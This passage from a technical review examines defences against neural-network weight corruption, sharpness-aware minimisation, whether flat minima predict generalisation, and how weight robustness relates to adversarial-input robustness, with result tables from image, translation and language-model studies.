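At a budget of 0.1, the defence improves accuracy by 11.7 points under one-step corruption but only 0.2 points under multi-step corruption. The resistant classifier was 1.8 points more accurate before corruption, so multi-step corruption reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary classifier's. At half the budget, the defence still gains 5.3 points under multi-step corruption, so some of its resistance is real. But one-step tests alone would overstate this resistance, because the classifier keeps 88.2% accuracy under one-step corruption at twice its training budget but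 only 55.3% under multi-step corruption half that size.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two weights and a loss gradient of (5, 0.01), and the loss curves only along the second weight, where the Hessian entry is 400. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the one-step corruption moves almost entirely along the first weight and raises the loss by 0.50, while the worst corruption moves mostly along the second and raises it by 2.03.

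Suppose that training against one-step corruptions cuts the first gradient entry from 5 to 0.5 and leaves everything else unchanged. The one-step corruption then raises the loss by 0.05, a tenth of the earlier increase, but the worst corruption still raises it by 2.00. Training has reduced the vulnerability only in the direction that the one-step search checks, which is not the most damaging one.

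A multi-step search still finds harmful weight corruptions because it recomputes the gradient at each step. With a step size of 0.05, it raises the loss by 0.95 after three steps.

A defence therefore needs testing with a stronger search than the one used in training. Otherwise, the test mainly shows whether training achieved its own objective. Sun and colleagues tested their networks only with one-step corruptions, which weakens their evidence that the networks resist corruption.

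Zhang and colleagues trained the translation models on two corruptions per batch under L∞ budgets. The models passed the stronger test, and the table shows their BLEU scores after multi-step corruption.

| Translator | Corruption | Ordinary | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | L2, 0.3 | 19.13 | 33.71 |
| German–English | L∞, 0.0005 | 24.89 | 31.61 |
| German–English | L∞, 0.01, 100 weights | 1.64 | 28.14 |
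| English–Vietnamese | L2, 0.24 | 11.78 | 23.65 |
| English–Vietnamese | L∞, 0.0005 | 6.66 | 28.59 |

The second training step may have helped, but the translators also differed from the CIFAR-10 classifier in architecture and in the norm used for training. The VOC detector was also trained with two steps, under an L2 budget of 0.02, yet it gained only 0.1 and 1.0 points against multi-step L2 corruptions of 0.1 and 0.2. It gained 21.2 points under an L∞ budget of 0.0001, so the number of training steps does not predict how well a defence will work.

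The large translation gains could still shrink under a better search for harmful corruptions. A more demanding test would try several step sizes and random starting points, then report the most harmful corruption found for each network.

### Resistance without better accuracy

On English–Vietnamese translation, both earlier methods made the model far more resistant to a multi-step corruption with an L∞ budget of 0.0005, but neither raised the BLEU score with uncorrupted weights by more than 0.07.

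| Training | Intact | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.64 | 6.66 |
| Sun and colleagues | 30.71 | 27.93 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 30.62 | 28.68 |
| Multi-step defence | 31.09 | 28.59 |

The network trained with adversarial weight perturbation had the highest score when corrupted and the lowest when intact. This suggests that resistance to corruption is not enough to improve accuracy. The multi-step defence may have improved accuracy for another reason, such as keeping the intact network's loss in the training objective.

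### Defending a single layer

Zhang and colleagues noticed that some upper layers stayed fragile even after the whole translator had trained against corruption, so they tried corrupting only the last decoder layer during training. The table gives BLEU scores after multi-step corruption of 100 weights, with the search covering either the whole model or only the last decoder layer.

| Translator and defended part | Intact | Whole model corrupted | Last decoder layer corrupted |
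|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, none | 30.64 | 16.54 | 0.98 |
| English–Vietnamese, all layers | 31.09 | 30.71 | 17.36 |
| English–Vietnamese, last decoder layer | 31.24 | 12.34 | 30.01 |
| German–English, none | 35.32 | 18.30 | 0.00 |
| German–English, all layers | 35.88 | 35.72 | 0.82 |
| German–English, last decoder layer | 35.44 | 18.10 | 22.45 |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the budget per weight was four or five times larger when the corruption stayed within one layer.

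Defending the last layer protected that layer very well. On English–Vietnamese, the model scored 30.01 after that layer was corrupted, compared with 0.98 without the defence. But when the search could attack other layers too, the defended model scored slightly lower than the undefended one, at 12.34 against 16.54. This drop may be partly chance. The undefended model's score falls from 30.59 to zero as the budget rises from 0.001 to 0.005, so small differences between models can have large effects in this range. On German–English, the single-layer defence barely changed the whole model's resistance.

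The single-layer defence was also trained with an L∞ budget more than three times as large as the all-layer defence's, so some of its extra protection may come from stronger corruptions rather than from concentrating on one layer.

On English–Vietnamese, the single-layer defence produced the highest score without corruption but the lowest under whole-model corruption. It is useful when faults are likely in one known place, such as a particular memory chip, but offers little protection against an attacker who can choose any weight.

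### Corrupting only the normalisation weights

Müller and colleagues found an even clearer case of training that improved accuracy without making the network harder to corrupt. They changed SAM so that it corrupts only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, typically about 0.1% of a network's weights, though training still updates every weight. The table shows their results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. Sharpness here is the largest rise in loss found by a 20-step search that could change each weight by up to about 0.5% of its size, after correcting for the scale of the classifier's final scores.

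| Weights corrupted in training | Accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.71 | 0.201 |
| All | 83.11 | 0.139 |
| Normalisation only | 84.19 | 0.296 |

The most accurate network was also the sharpest. Full SAM made the classifier more resistant than ordinary training did, but normalisation-only SAM made it less resistant by this measure. The same pattern appeared with two other budgets and with an adaptive version of SAM. Müller and colleagues report some exceptions under other measures of sharpness, but conclude that flatter minima may not be the only reason SAM improves accuracy.

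Corrupting fewer weights does not explain the gain either. Corrupting an equally small number of randomly chosen weights gave an accuracy of only 80.97%, barely above ordinary training. Choosing the same number of weights by estimated importance, based on squared gradients, gave 83.14%. The normalisation weights seem to have a special role, which fits the earlier finding that they are unusually fragile for their number. Their scales tended to grow during normalisation-only SAM.

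The advantage of normalisation-only SAM over full SAM depends on the setting. It shrank from 1.08 points to 0.12 when Müller and colleagues altered the training images more heavily. On ImageNet, the best ResNet-50s trained with full SAM and normalisation-only SAM reached 78.14% and 77.87% respectively, compared with 77.03% for ordinary training. Small vision Transformers benefited much more from normalisation-only SAM. One scored 63.79% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, 64.70% with full SAM and 69.84% with normalisation-only SAM.

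Normalisation-only SAM also takes somewhat less time than full SAM, because the program doesn't need to store the first gradient for most weights. Corrupting only the normalisation layers in the last third of the network cut the extra time that SAM adds to training by more than half, with little loss of accuracy.

### Training for large weight noise

Networks on analogue chips need to be accurate despite noisy weights. Jacobson and colleagues compared SAM with random-noise training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so that larger weights would not make the noise relatively smaller. Each score is an average over three trained networks and ten draws of noise. The table shows the best result for each method at each noise level, including versions that increased the corruption during training in proportion to the square of the elapsed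 time.

| Test noise | Ordinary | SAM | SAM, growing | Noise training | Noise training, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 79.12 | 79.49 | 77.65 | 78.26 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.82 | 77.13 | 76.26 | 77.00 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 66.51 | 68.11 | 71.04 | 72.43 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 53.61 | 60.24 | 61.36 | 65.27 |

SAM worked best against small noise, and random-noise training worked best against large noise. Without noise, SAM reached 81.15% accuracy and ordinary training 79.31%, while random-noise training stayed below 79%. Part of SAM's advantage under small noise therefore comes from its higher accuracy without noise.

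Stronger SAM corruptions did not help against stronger noise. The best constant budget was 0.2 or 0.3 at every noise level. With a budget of 0.8, accuracy at the highest noise level was 19.02%, far below the accuracy from ordinary training.

Jacobson and colleagues trace this failure to vanishing gradients. Large corruptions quickly push training into flat regions, where SAM's gradients are very small, so training stalls before it reaches a low loss. Random noise has a similar but weaker effect.

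The gradients were smallest early in training, when the updates are normally largest. A schedule that starts with no corruption and gradually increases it avoids much of this problem. With this schedule, SAM's best final budget rose from 0.3 to 1.0. On Tiny-ImageNet, at a noise level of 0.05, the schedule raised SAM's accuracy on the noisy training set from 12.82% to 51.64%, so it helped the network fit the training data under noise as well as generalise.

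The training method also affects when to stop. With ordinary training and with SAM, accuracy under noise peaked partway through training and then declined, even though ordinary training kept improving the noise-free score. With strong random noise in training, accuracy under noise levelled off instead.

Random-noise training worked better with slightly more noise than was expected on the chip. For test noise of 0.07, training with noise of 0.08 gave 61.36% accuracy, compared with 59.39% for training with 0.07. Jacobson and colleagues support this with a bound on the loss on new data. The bound adds the training loss under noise, which rises as the training noise increases, to a term that depends on the size of the weights relative to that noise, which falls. The total can therefore be lowest at a training noise above the level expected on the chip.

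They also simulated two kinds of memory device. In resistive memory (RRAM), which has large errors, accuracy was 65.61% with ordinary training, 68.42% with the best constant SAM budget and 74.33% with growing random noise. SAM did worse with a growing budget, scoring 66.16%. In SONOS, a type of flash memory with errors about a tenth as large, ordinary training scored 79.31%, the same as without errors, and SAM with a growing budget scored 80.84%. Because the errors on this device did not lower the ordinary network's accuracy, SAM's lead came from higher accuracy overall rather than greater resistance to errors.

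### Language models

SAM's accuracy gains on images have not carried over easily to language-model pretraining. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that SAM usually gave a worse validation loss than AdamW, the standard training method, despite using twice as much computation per step.

They attribute this to the way SAM reduces sharpness. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. SAM can reduce sharpness by making the logits less sensitive to the weights, which changes the function the network computes, or by moving the logits to a region where the loss is less sensitive to them.

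The second route can reward overconfidence. If a model gives a word probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that word's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A model therefore lowers this part of the sharpness by becoming more certain, even of the wrong word.

Singh and colleagues measured both routes while training with AdamW. In vision Transformers, the two routes contributed about equally for most of training. In language models, the logit route dominated after the first few steps, and the two usually had opposing effects.

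Functional-SAM removes the logit route by using the original weights to calculate how the loss responds to the outputs. It still uses the corrupted weights to calculate how the outputs respond to the weights. A second change scales the corruption the way AdamW scales its updates. Combining the two changes beat AdamW at several model sizes, including models with at least a billion weights. Both methods were given the same number of training steps, so the combined method used about twice as much computation.

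SAM has worked better when applied after pretraining. Singh and colleagues name fine-tuning, where the weights move only a short distance, as its most notable success in language. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) extends SAM to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and reports that it reduces distribution sharpening, in which such training narrows the range of answers a model gives.

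SAM can make a pretrained model's abilities more resistant to later changes even when it does not improve the model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* treats fine-tuning as a corruption and measures the resulting rise in the pretraining loss, called forgetting. In models with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised this loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. Both models had learned the code equally well.

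SAM's base models had a similar or worse pretraining loss. They forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. This suggests that slower learning doesn't fully explain the result, although less thoroughly trained models can be less fragile.

The benefit also appeared in the billion-weight model described earlier, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Using SAM for another 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics problems by 31% compared with the standard recipe. The extra computation is modest because those tokens are a small part of the total training.

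Like SAM, a higher peak learning rate made small models forget less, and so did lowering the rate over a shorter period at the end of training. For the model with 60 million weights, lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the least forgetting for a given level of learning.

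## Does low sensitivity to weight corruption predict generalisation?

Among small image classifiers trained in similar ways, those that best resist weight corruption often do best on new data too. In Transformers, the relationship is often weak and sometimes reversed. No study has shown that the resistance itself improves generalisation.

The debate often conflates three claims. The weakest is that flat solutions, where corruption raises the loss only slightly, tend to generalise better, whatever the reason. Researchers can test this by measuring flatness and generalisation in many networks. A stronger claim is that flatness causes the better generalisation. To test this, they must change only the flatness. The third claim is that methods designed to find flat solutions may raise accuracy in some other way, with flatness as a by-product.

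### Why flat minima might generalise

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in a 1994 conference paper, and more fully in 1997, that a network at a flat minimum is simple. They relied on the minimum description length principle, under which the model that takes the fewest bits to describe should generalise best. Suppose all the weights lie between −1 and 1. If each can be wrong by up to 1/16 without harm, 16 grid values cover the range and each weight takes 4 bits. If each can be wrong by only 1/256, the grid needs 256 values and each weight takes 8 bits, so the description is twice as long.

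Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flatness alone does not ensure a short description, and that the minimum should also be equally flat for each weight. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) restates this condition. Worst-case sharpness is therefore a poor proxy for description length. If one weight in a million needs 20 bits and the rest need 4, that weight adds only 16 extra bits to the description, but it may determine the worst case.

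A more common argument assumes that the loss on new data, as a function of the weights, has the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. The trained weights are then slightly away from the minimum of the new loss. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 where the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 where it is 100. Nobody has established that the assumption holds for large networks.

Neither argument explains why training would find flat minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) treats this as a separate claim, the "volume hypothesis" that gradient descent favours minima occupying a large volume of weight space. Even together, the two hypotheses do not explain why deep learning works well only with large datasets, and flat minima may generalise badly when there is little data.

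### Batch size, sharpness and accuracy

Keskar and colleagues revived the idea to explain why training with large batches tends to produce less accurate networks. They trained six networks five times with each batch size. The table shows average accuracy on new data and average sharpness. Sharpness is the largest rise in loss found at nearby weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the trained weights. MNIST contains handwritten digits and TIMIT contains recorded speech.

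| Network and data | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
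| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

In every row, the sharper network is less accurate, but this pattern does not hold across rows. The sharpest network, the deep CIFAR-10 classifier trained with large batches, is more accurate than both shallow CIFAR-10 classifiers. Larger increases in sharpness do not correspond to larger losses of accuracy either. On MNIST, sharpness rises 167-fold and accuracy falls by 0.2 points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rises less than ninefold and accuracy falls by 3.1 points.

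Changing the batch size also changes other things, such as the number of updates. A pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes 196 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, so their large-batch networks had not simply been stopped too early. But *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) soon examined how to close the generalisation gap, and a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes experiments that eliminated it by adjusting the number of updates.

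Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with altered training images, adversarial training and a more cautious update rule. These methods narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to relatively sharp minima, which weakens the case that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy.

### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested the correlation on a much larger scale. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They varied seven settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and width, and trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold. They compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the error on new data minus the error on the training data.

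The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it does not. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gaps of 5, 7, 6 and 9 points. The sharper network has the larger gap in five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

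A high τ can be misleading. In these experiments, a measure that recorded only a network's depth would reach 0.362, because depth affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in a single setting, then averaged the results. The depth-only measure drops to 0.11 on this test. Sharpness-based measures, including the one from Keskar and colleagues, performed best overall, while many measures based on the size of the weights performed poorly or had a negative correlation.

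Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averaging can hide failures. A measure can be right 90% of the time on average and still rank every pair wrongly in one situation out of ten. They ran thousands of experiments and scored 24 measures by their worst situation. Every measure was wrong every time under at least one change of settings, although most predicted the effect of more training data well.

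A measure that fails this severe standard may still help someone who uses ordinary settings. But the standard is reasonable for an explanation, because if flatness were the reason networks generalise, its relationship with generalisation should not reverse when a network becomes wider.

Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a measure can predict generalisation well without causing it. A support vector machine, a linear classifier, uses the smallest weights that separate the training examples by a fixed margin. Small weights are then associated with low error on new data, but doubling all the weights after training changes none of the classifier's predictions. The same reasoning rules out unscaled sharpness as a direct cause, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make it far sharper without changing any prediction.

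### The PAC-Bayes bound

Zhang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound to draw a theoretical link between corruption and generalisation. Such a bound requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights, fixed before training. After training, the single network is replaced by random noisy copies of it. The closer their distribution is to the prior, the less their average error on new data can exceed their average error on the training data.

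Their prior draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The copies differ from the trained network by random corruptions of L2 length ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, and ignoring a remainder that becomes negligible for small ε,

error on new data ≤ training error + average loss change + √[(C + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1))]

where the loss is the error rate and, for k weights w,

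C = (ε² + ‖w‖²)/(2σ²) − k/2 + (k/2)·ln(kσ²/ε²)

C measures how far the cloud is from the prior. A larger ε makes C smaller, but it also raises the average loss change unless the loss is flat around w, so flatness helps by allowing a larger ε. The theorem assumes that the error on new data is convex near w, so that the noisy copies do no better on average than the intact network.

Zhang and colleagues then state a version that replaces the average loss change with the worst-case one. For an L2 budget, C stays the same and the average cannot exceed the maximum, so this version is never tighter. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer training against the worst corruption. If anything, it supports training with random noise, which Foret and colleagues found less effective than gradient-based corruption.

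### How large is the bound?

The bound is smallest when σ² = (ε² + ‖w‖²)/k, which gives

C = (k/2)·ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ε²)

This choice makes the bound look tighter than it should, because the prior is not supposed to depend on the trained weights. For a network with 21 million weights, about the size of ResNet-34, the logarithm is 13.8 and C is about 145 million if the L2 norm of the weights is 1,000 times that of the corruption. With 50,000 training examples, 2(N − 1) is about 100,000. Dividing C by this gives 1,450, and the square root is 38.

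The theorem then guarantees that the error rate on new data is at most the other two terms plus about 38. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty, or "vacuous". Reducing the square root to 1 would require about 73 million training examples, or a corruption ten times as long as the weight vector.

The description-length argument has the same problem. This value of C corresponds to about 10 bits per weight, or 209 million bits in total. The labels of 50,000 images in ten classes contain at most 166,000 bits. By this count, describing the network takes over 1,000 times as many bits as listing the training labels.

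A vacuous bound can still suggest which quantities are worth measuring, but it can't show which of two networks will do better, because bounds of 30 and 38 allow every possible error rate for both. Jiang and colleagues conclude that proving such a bound is not evidence of a causal link in practice. Dziugaite and colleagues note that some published bounds even change in the wrong direction, growing as the training set grows while the actual generalisation gap shrinks. Zhang and colleagues write that their theorem may explain their accuracy gains, but given these numbers, that remains a conjecture.

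Some bounds are non-vacuous, meaning that they give meaningful numbers. Dziugaite and Roy obtained one in 2017 by optimising the bound directly. Tsai and colleagues also report non-vacuous bounds, but these limit the difference between corrupted networks' losses on training data and on new data, not the error of the intact network. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that flatness-based bounds are still sensitive to rescaling and are not tight for arbitrary networks on the kind of data it studies.

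### Correlations in Transformers

Jiang and colleagues studied convolutional networks trained on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the correlation also holds for Transformers, using adaptive sharpness to remove the effect of most rescalings. They measured the worst case under an L∞ budget, usually allowing each weight to change by 0.2% of its size. They found neither a strong correlation nor evidence that the flattest networks generalise well.

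The first experiment covered 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet with different image alterations, weight penalties and other settings. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.

The result depended partly on how they treated the scale of the networks' output scores. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 2 points above the other, and a corruption can reduce that lead by 5%, which raises the loss by 0.012. If all the scores are five times as large, the lead is 10 and the same 5% reduction raises the loss by only 0.00003. The second classifier's loss therefore appears over 400 times flatter, even though both classifiers give identical answers.

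Without a correction for this, the flattest vision Transformers tended to have the highest error. With the correction, the networks formed two clusters by sharpness, depending on whether training had randomly switched off parts of the network. These clusters did not separate accurate networks from inaccurate ones.

The next experiment tested the base version of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, flatter versions did consistently worse. This is probably because a high learning rate tends to produce a flatter network but also overwrites more of what CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset.

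The cleanest experiment used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed, so no training setting could affect both sharpness and error. On one set of unusual sentences, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Yet the correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04 on all four tests shown.

### Why the correlation can disappear

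To test whether Transformers or large datasets explained their earlier results, Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10. They trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision Transformers, kept those with at most 1% training error and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same image alterations, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, τ was only 0.30 with one way of handling the output scale and −0.36 with the other. The vision Transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same alterations.

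An invented example shows how pooling can reverse a correlation. Three networks trained on plain images have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 6%, 7% and 8%. Three trained on altered images have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 3%, 4% and 5%. Within each group, error rises with sharpness, so τ is 1. But in every pair drawn from different groups, the sharper network has the lower error, which brings τ for all six networks down to −0.2.

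Training noise may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that batch size, learning rate and other commonly varied settings all change the amount of random noise in training. A study that mostly varies these settings may therefore observe the same trend many times. More noise often leads to flatter minima, and it often improves accuracy when small convolutional networks are trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, the same settings can reduce accuracy.

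The best measure also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a diagonal linear network, in which each input's coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average sharpness depends on the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and worst-case sharpness depends on the largest one. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), since its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 2, but sharper in the worst case, since its largest coefficient is 1 rather than 0.5. Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when all of them matter about equally.

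*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* reaches a similar conclusion from classification experiments. Networks with tighter boundaries between classes could be sharper even when they generalised perfectly. In such cases, sharpness reflects the function the task requires, and a flatter network might be a worse fit.

### Correcting for the symmetries of attention

A possible reply is that researchers have been measuring the wrong sharpness. Like rescaling, reordering the hidden units of a simple network changes its weights without changing its function (*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, 2026). Reordering is harmless here because it also leaves the usual sharpness measures unchanged.

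According to *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025), attention layers allow many more such changes. The relevance scores depend on the product of two matrices, Q and the transpose of K. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix A, and K by the transposed inverse of A, leaves that product unchanged. If Q and K each have 64 columns, A has 4,096 entries that can vary. Adaptive sharpness accounts only for changes that rescale individual weights.

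Suppose Q and K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Under a 5% relative budget, their zeros cannot change. Let A have a 5 in its top-right corner and otherwise match the identity. Q then gains an entry of 5 and K gains an entry of −5, but the attention scores stay the same. The 5 can change by up to 0.25, which changes the top-right entry of the product. No corruption of the original matrices within the 5% budget could change that entry. Adaptive sharpness can therefore differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

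da Silva and colleagues treat all the equivalent settings of the weights as a single point. They ignore movement between equivalent settings and measure distance along the shortest curved paths in the space that remains. They tested two versions of this "geodesic" sharpness, which use slightly different definitions of distance. The table gives τ between sharpness and the generalisation gap. A positive value means that flatter networks have smaller gaps.

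| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, version 1 | Geodesic, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The correction strengthens every correlation, so symmetries probably hide some of the relationship. However, in two of the three settings, the sharpest networks generalise best. This limits the measure's use for prediction, as da Silva and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody yet knows in advance whether the correlation will be positive or negative.

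The diagonal networks' task had a sparse answer, which plausibly explains the sign. Because 90% of the true coefficients were zero, good solutions should have a few large coefficients, which makes them sharp in the worst case.

The learning rate may again explain the CLIP result, although da Silva and colleagues did not test this. A model fine-tuned with a low learning rate stays sharp and fits the training images less closely, which keeps the gap between its training and test error small. A model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test error. For example, a model with 20% training error and 28% test error has a gap of 8 points, while a more accurate model with 5% and 25% has a gap of 20 points.

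The BERT result is the best evidence here for the flat-minima idea. These models come from the same set of runs that Andriushchenko and colleagues sampled, so again only the seed differs. If sharpness and the gap were unrelated, τ for 35 models would typically lie within about 0.12 of zero, so the observed 0.38 is unlikely to be chance. The result has limited practical value because all these models perform almost equally well on ordinary test sentences.

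*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces another measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. Researchers have now tried so many definitions that some will correlate well by luck, so a new measure needs testing on networks and tasks that were not used to design it.

### Flat networks that only memorise

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to lower sharpness, so its accuracy gains on images are closer to experimental evidence than a correlation would be. But the flatness may still be a by-product of SAM rather than the cause of the gains.

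*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies this question in networks small enough for proofs. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers and train on 100 examples. Sharpness here is the trace of the Hessian, which determines the average loss change at a minimum. SAM computes each corruption from a single example.

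| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

If a network has no biases (the constants that a layer adds to its signals), every solution of minimum sharpness provably generalises, given enough examples. For networks with batch normalisation, the proof also requires a special kind of training set, although SAM succeeded without such a set.

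When networks have biases, some of the flattest solutions only memorise the training data. Wen and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per training example, each active only for that example. It gives the right answer for 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs and outputs zero for the rest. They also construct a network that is right for every input, using four working units, one for each combination of the first two numbers in the input.

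Both networks have exactly the same sharpness, as measured by the trace. At a solution that fits every training example, the trace is twice the average of ‖∇f‖², where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output for one example. For this task, ‖∇f‖² is at least 2√31, so the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3. Both networks reach that minimum. This measure of flatness therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that has learned nothing beyond its training examples.

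Seeking flatness can hurt generalisation. In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but that solution was far less accurate on new inputs. Its accuracy began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data.

With layer normalisation, memorising solutions are again among the flattest, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Minimum sharpness cannot explain this result, because it does not distinguish between the two kinds of solution. Something else about the path SAM takes must matter, but Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

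These are toy networks, and the proofs concern average sharpness, so a worst-case measure might distinguish some of the solutions. But there is similar evidence from realistic image classifiers, where the version of SAM that corrupts only the normalisation weights could make a network both more accurate and sharper than ordinary training did.

An experiment that changes flatness alone may not be possible. Rescaling the weights changes plain sharpness but not the function, so generalisation stays the same. A measure that is unaffected by all such rescaling can usually change only if the function does too, and the new function could then explain any gain in accuracy.

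## Does resistance to weight corruption carry over to adversarial inputs?

Resistance to weight corruption carries over only partly to adversarial inputs. Image classifiers trained with SAM withstand very small adversarial changes better than ordinarily trained ones, without losing accuracy, but networks trained on adversarial inputs are far more robust. Combining the two kinds of training usually works better than adversarial training alone. Resistance to weight corruption measured on ordinary inputs is little guarantee of adversarial robustness, because a small weight change can ruin a network's robustness to adversarial inputs while barely affecting its accuracy on ordinary ones.

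### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most harmful nearby version that a search can find:

min over w of the average over examples of [max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(w; x + δ)]

Here x is an input, δ is the change to it, r is the input budget and L(w; x + δ) is the loss on that one example. The usual way to search for δ is the multi-step method PGD, applied here to the pixels rather than the weights. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a network still classifies correctly under such an attack.

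Robustness gained through adversarial training generalises poorly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. It reached 84% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43% on the test images, a gap of 41 points. They note that the gap in ordinary training is always below 10 points. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at epoch 103, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, call this robust overfitting, where the loss on adversarial training examples keeps falling while the loss on adversarial test examples eventually rises.

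Wu, Xia and Wang found that the gap widened as the adversarial loss became sharper around the weights. To measure this sharpness, they moved the weights in a random direction and built new adversarial examples for the altered network. Two earlier studies did not find this link. They had reused examples built for the original network, which underestimates the adversarial loss.

However, a flat loss was not enough for high robustness. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods they compared, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network had reached only about 60% on the training images. Stutz and colleagues also found a strong correlation between flatness and robustness across many models, but some activation functions made the loss flatter without clearly improving robustness. Both groups measured the flatness of the adversarial loss, whereas Sun and colleagues'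 indicator uses the ordinary loss.

### How a weight change can imitate an input change

A linear layer turns an input x into Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by A adds Ax. If Ax = Wδ, the two changes have the same effect on the rest of the network.

Every input change has a matching weight change of this kind, provided that x is not all zeros. By the formula of Evans and Tanner, the smallest one has an L2 norm of

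‖Wδ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Suppose W has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the input is x = (3, 4), and the input change is δ = (0.1, 0). This input change raises the layer's first output by 0.1. Adding 0.012 and 0.016 to the first row of W has the same effect, and this weight change has size 0.1/5 = 0.02. If no corruption of this layer up to size 0.02 can change the network's answer for x, then this input change can't either.

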